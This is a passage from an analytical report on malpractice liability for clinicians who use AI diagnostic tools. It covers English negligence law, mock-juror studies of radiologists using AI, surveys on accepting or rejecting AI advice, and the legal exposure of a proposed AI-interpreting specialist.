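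Knowledge of these rules may be limited. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* surveyed 109 staff at one Romanian centre, including managers, lawyers and IT staff as well as clinicians. It found that 24.8% were familiar with the AI Act and 67.9% with the EU's data protection law. Staff who knew more about liability also felt more confident about disclosing AI errors, although the survey cannot show that knowledge caused the confidence.

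### The United Kingdom

In English law, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did and that opinion withstands logical analysis. This test is hard to apply to a new tool, because doctors may not yet have formed an opinion on when to rely on it. The kind of guidance Smith and colleagues want from regulators would give courts something to refer to.

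Proving causation can be as hard as proving carelessness. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay in diagnosing a lymphoma had reduced a man's estimated chance of cure from 42% to 25%. He lost because he would probably not have been cured even with a prompt diagnosis. If the patient with the missed lung cancer had started with a 42% chance, her claim could fail for the same reason, however poor the specialist's advice. Many American states would allow her to claim for the lost chance.

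The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it is uncertain whether software supplied without a physical medium such as a disc counts as a product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, is reviewing this area. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article on the UK and Ireland, observed that courts had seemed reluctant to hold developers liable and had placed the final decision with the clinician. An NHS patient would usually claim against the hospital trust, which is liable for its staff, so adding an employed specialist would affect which actions the court examined more than who paid compensation.

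### How mock jurors judge radiologists

With so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Bernstein and colleagues' study in NEJM AI (2025) recruited 1,334 American adults. Each participant read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, then judged whether the radiologist had met their duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the two groups as 652 and 682 people. The study randomly assigned participants to five versions of the story, four of which are shown in this table.

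| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

These figures come from Xi and Shroff (2025), *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, and from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, which sells radiology software. Xi and Shroff appear to have reversed some of the comparison figures, so the table arranges them to match AZmed's account.

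The radiologist made the same error in every version, but participants judged it more harshly when the AI had found the abnormality. When the AI had also missed it, they did not judge the radiologist significantly less harshly than when no AI was used.

Participants blamed the radiologist less when they were told about the AI's errors. In the fifth version, the AI found the abnormality, but participants learned that half of its positive results were false alarms. This lowered the share siding with the patient in the brain bleed case from 72.9% to 48.8%. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that when the AI had also missed the bleed, disclosing its rate of wrong negative results lowered the share from half to a third.

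These error rates are close to those in the referral clinic, where half of the flags are false alarms and ten of the 820 unflagged patients, or 1.2%, have cancer. A steward's records could therefore help a radiologist's defence. But the 1% figure may persuade jurors more than it should. If 1% of patients have a disease and software flags half of all scans at random, the software is useless, yet only about 1% of its negative results will be wrong. An expert witness would also need to give the jury the prevalence and the sensitivity.

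A radiologist may also reduce blame by reading the scan before seeing the AI's result. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* tested this with 282 participants. The study appeared in Nature Health in March 2026, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with neurological symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that breaks up clots and suffered irreversible brain damage.

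In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. Among participants given the single-reading version, 106 of 142 (74.7%) found a breach of duty, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) given the double-reading version. The difference was about 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 33).

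The radiologist who read the scan twice made the same mistake both times, but participants seem to have taken the extra reading as a sign of care. An extra reading takes time, though, which is especially a problem in an emergency. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a double reading would reduce blame when the AI also misses the abnormality.

Real juries hear witnesses, see the scans and deliberate, so these percentages do not predict verdicts. Comparisons between versions of the story are more informative because only one feature changed at a time.

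### Following advice and rejecting it

Another experiment suggests that German doctors judge colleagues in much the same way. In 2023 and 2024, Tacconelli and colleagues surveyed American and German adults, as well as doctors at four German academic hospitals. All read about a patient harmed by chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

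| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US adults (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German doctors (248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.5 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Nonstandard dose, accepted | 5.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Nonstandard dose, rejected | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

All three groups thought it less reasonable to reject standard advice from the AI than to accept it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, they judged accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* reported an earlier American experiment with 2,000 adults, which also found that following standard care and following the AI's advice each reduced blame.

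Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from using AI. Their results support this for a tool that a hospital has already adopted, but the experiment tested only one scenario, which involved treatment rather than diagnosis. They also excluded nearly half of the American respondents for failing attention checks or not finishing. Academic doctors may judge differently from the experts whom German courts appoint.

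These studies give some support to the AMA's demand for protection when physicians decline AI advice. A radiologist who expects to be blamed for rejecting a correct flag, but not for accepting a wrong one, has a reason to accept every flag. If she did, she would no longer correct the tool's false alarms. Disclosing error rates seems a better remedy than complete immunity, since it could reduce unfair blame and still leave careless doctors liable.

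Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible when an AI system causes harm. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take responsibility and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

The public may also blame hospitals. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that participants held hospitals more responsible for harm when AI was involved than when a physician had acted alone, and said they would be more likely to complain or take legal action. These reactions were weaker when the physician had worked interactively with the AI. An interpreting specialist might have a similar effect, but the experiment concerned physicians working with AI, and patients could see an extra adviser as a sign that their own doctor did not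 understand the tool.

### The specialist as a new defendant

No court appears to have ruled on a case involving a specialist who interprets AI diagnostic tools, so the likely legal effects must be inferred from related cases. One is that the patient would have another person to sue.

An interpreting specialist could owe a legal duty to a patient she has never met. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), a nurse practitioner phoned a hospital doctor about admitting a patient. The hospital did not admit the patient, who died of sepsis three days later. The Minnesota Supreme Court allowed the family's claim against the doctor to proceed because he could have foreseen that the nurse practitioner would rely on his decision. Courts in some other states have refused to find a duty when a doctor gave informal advice to a colleague. An interpreting specialist would be more exposed to liability than a doctor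 giving informal advice, because advising on particular patients would be her job.

A specialist from the software supplier could also expose the supplier to liability. In *Hurley v. Heart Physicians* (2006), a family claimed that a pacemaker company's representative had suggested turning the device down when its manual called for replacement. Connecticut's supreme court held that the learned intermediary doctrine might not protect the company if its representative had contradicted its written warnings. A software supplier could face the same argument if its specialist told a doctor to ignore the 2 mm limit on slices.

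However, a hospital that hired an independent specialist to protect patients might also strengthen the developer's defence if the software failed. The developer's lawyers could argue that the hospital had employed an expert who understood the software and had received every warning. The learned intermediary doctrine fits opaque software badly because the treating doctor cannot assess it, and the specialist would partly fill that gap.

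| Party | How a specialist could help its defence | How she could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Treating physician | He sought expert advice before acting | He ignored her advice, or never called her |
| Hospital | It took reasonable steps to check results | It has to answer for her mistakes as well |
| Developer | It warned someone able to understand the risks | She noticed a fault and reported it, and the developer did nothing |

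Relying on the specialist would protect the physician only if it was reasonable to do so. It would not help him much if he had kept a relevant fact from her. If she misread the audit and he had no reason to doubt her, she and the hospital would be more likely to be liable.

A patient who could sue the specialist as well as the physician would not normally be entitled to more compensation for the same injury. She might find it easier to prove that somebody was careless, but the two might spend much of the case blaming each other. A hospital that insured them together could reduce this conflict.

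### A new record of advice

Written advice from a specialist would give a court evidence, which a phone call or a glance at the screen would not. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions already keep AI findings permanently with the images. If they also kept the specialist's note there, a court could see at which step an error occurred.

The wording of the note could then decide who is liable. If the specialist had stated the one-in-22 risk instead of giving a general assurance, the court would focus instead on whether the physician had discussed that risk with the patient. The steward's figures would let the specialist show how she calculated the risk. Without them, the jury would hear about the one missed cancer but not about the 21 similar patients for whom the advice was right.

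The record could also hurt a careful physician. Participants in the NEJM AI study blamed the radiologist more when a correct AI had disagreed with the radiologist. A jury might be even harsher on a physician who had rejected warnings from both an AI and a specialist. Researchers could test this by adding a specialist to the same scenarios and varying the specialist's advice.

Hospitals that fear such evidence might give advice only by phone. That would not reliably protect anyone, because witnesses could remember the call differently, and it would keep the steward from learning how often the specialist was right. Many American states shield hospitals' internal quality reviews from lawsuits, but advice used to treat a particular patient belongs in the medical record. A hospital therefore has good reason to keep routine audits separate from consultations.

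### A possible new standard of care

If many hospitals employed interpreting specialists, courts might begin to expect physicians to consult them. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) predicts that the standard of care may come to include AI. A patient's lawyer could argue that it should also include expert help with AI, and that a physician who acted on a confusing result without consulting a specialist was negligent.

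Courts can require a precaution before most hospitals adopt it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios that could have received storm warnings, although few tugs carried them. But radios were cheap and their benefit was clear. No clinical trial has shown that interpreting specialists improve diagnoses, so a court would have much less reason to require them.

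Hospital policy could create an expectation sooner. Suppose a hospital requires physicians to call the specialist about any score between 0.4 and 0.6. If a physician acted on a score of 0.55 at 2 a.m. without calling, because the specialist worked only during the day, the patient's lawyer could show the jury the rule. Before adopting it, the hospital should either provide night cover or specify what physicians must do without it.

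Professional bodies could also influence the standard. Ridley reports in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* that Price and colleagues advised physicians in 2019 to learn when to use an algorithm and how much to trust it, and to press their professional organisations to evaluate the algorithms used in their field. If those organisations concluded that ordinary clinicians could safely interpret a particular tool after training, a physician with that training would have a strong answer to the claim that he should have called a specialist.

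Small hospitals would face the greatest liability risk under a rigid standard. Tacconelli and colleagues describe reasonableness as depending partly on available resources, so a court might not expect a rural clinic to employ a specialist. The court could still expect the clinic to find out whether the software suits its patients, and to stop using it if nobody can tell.
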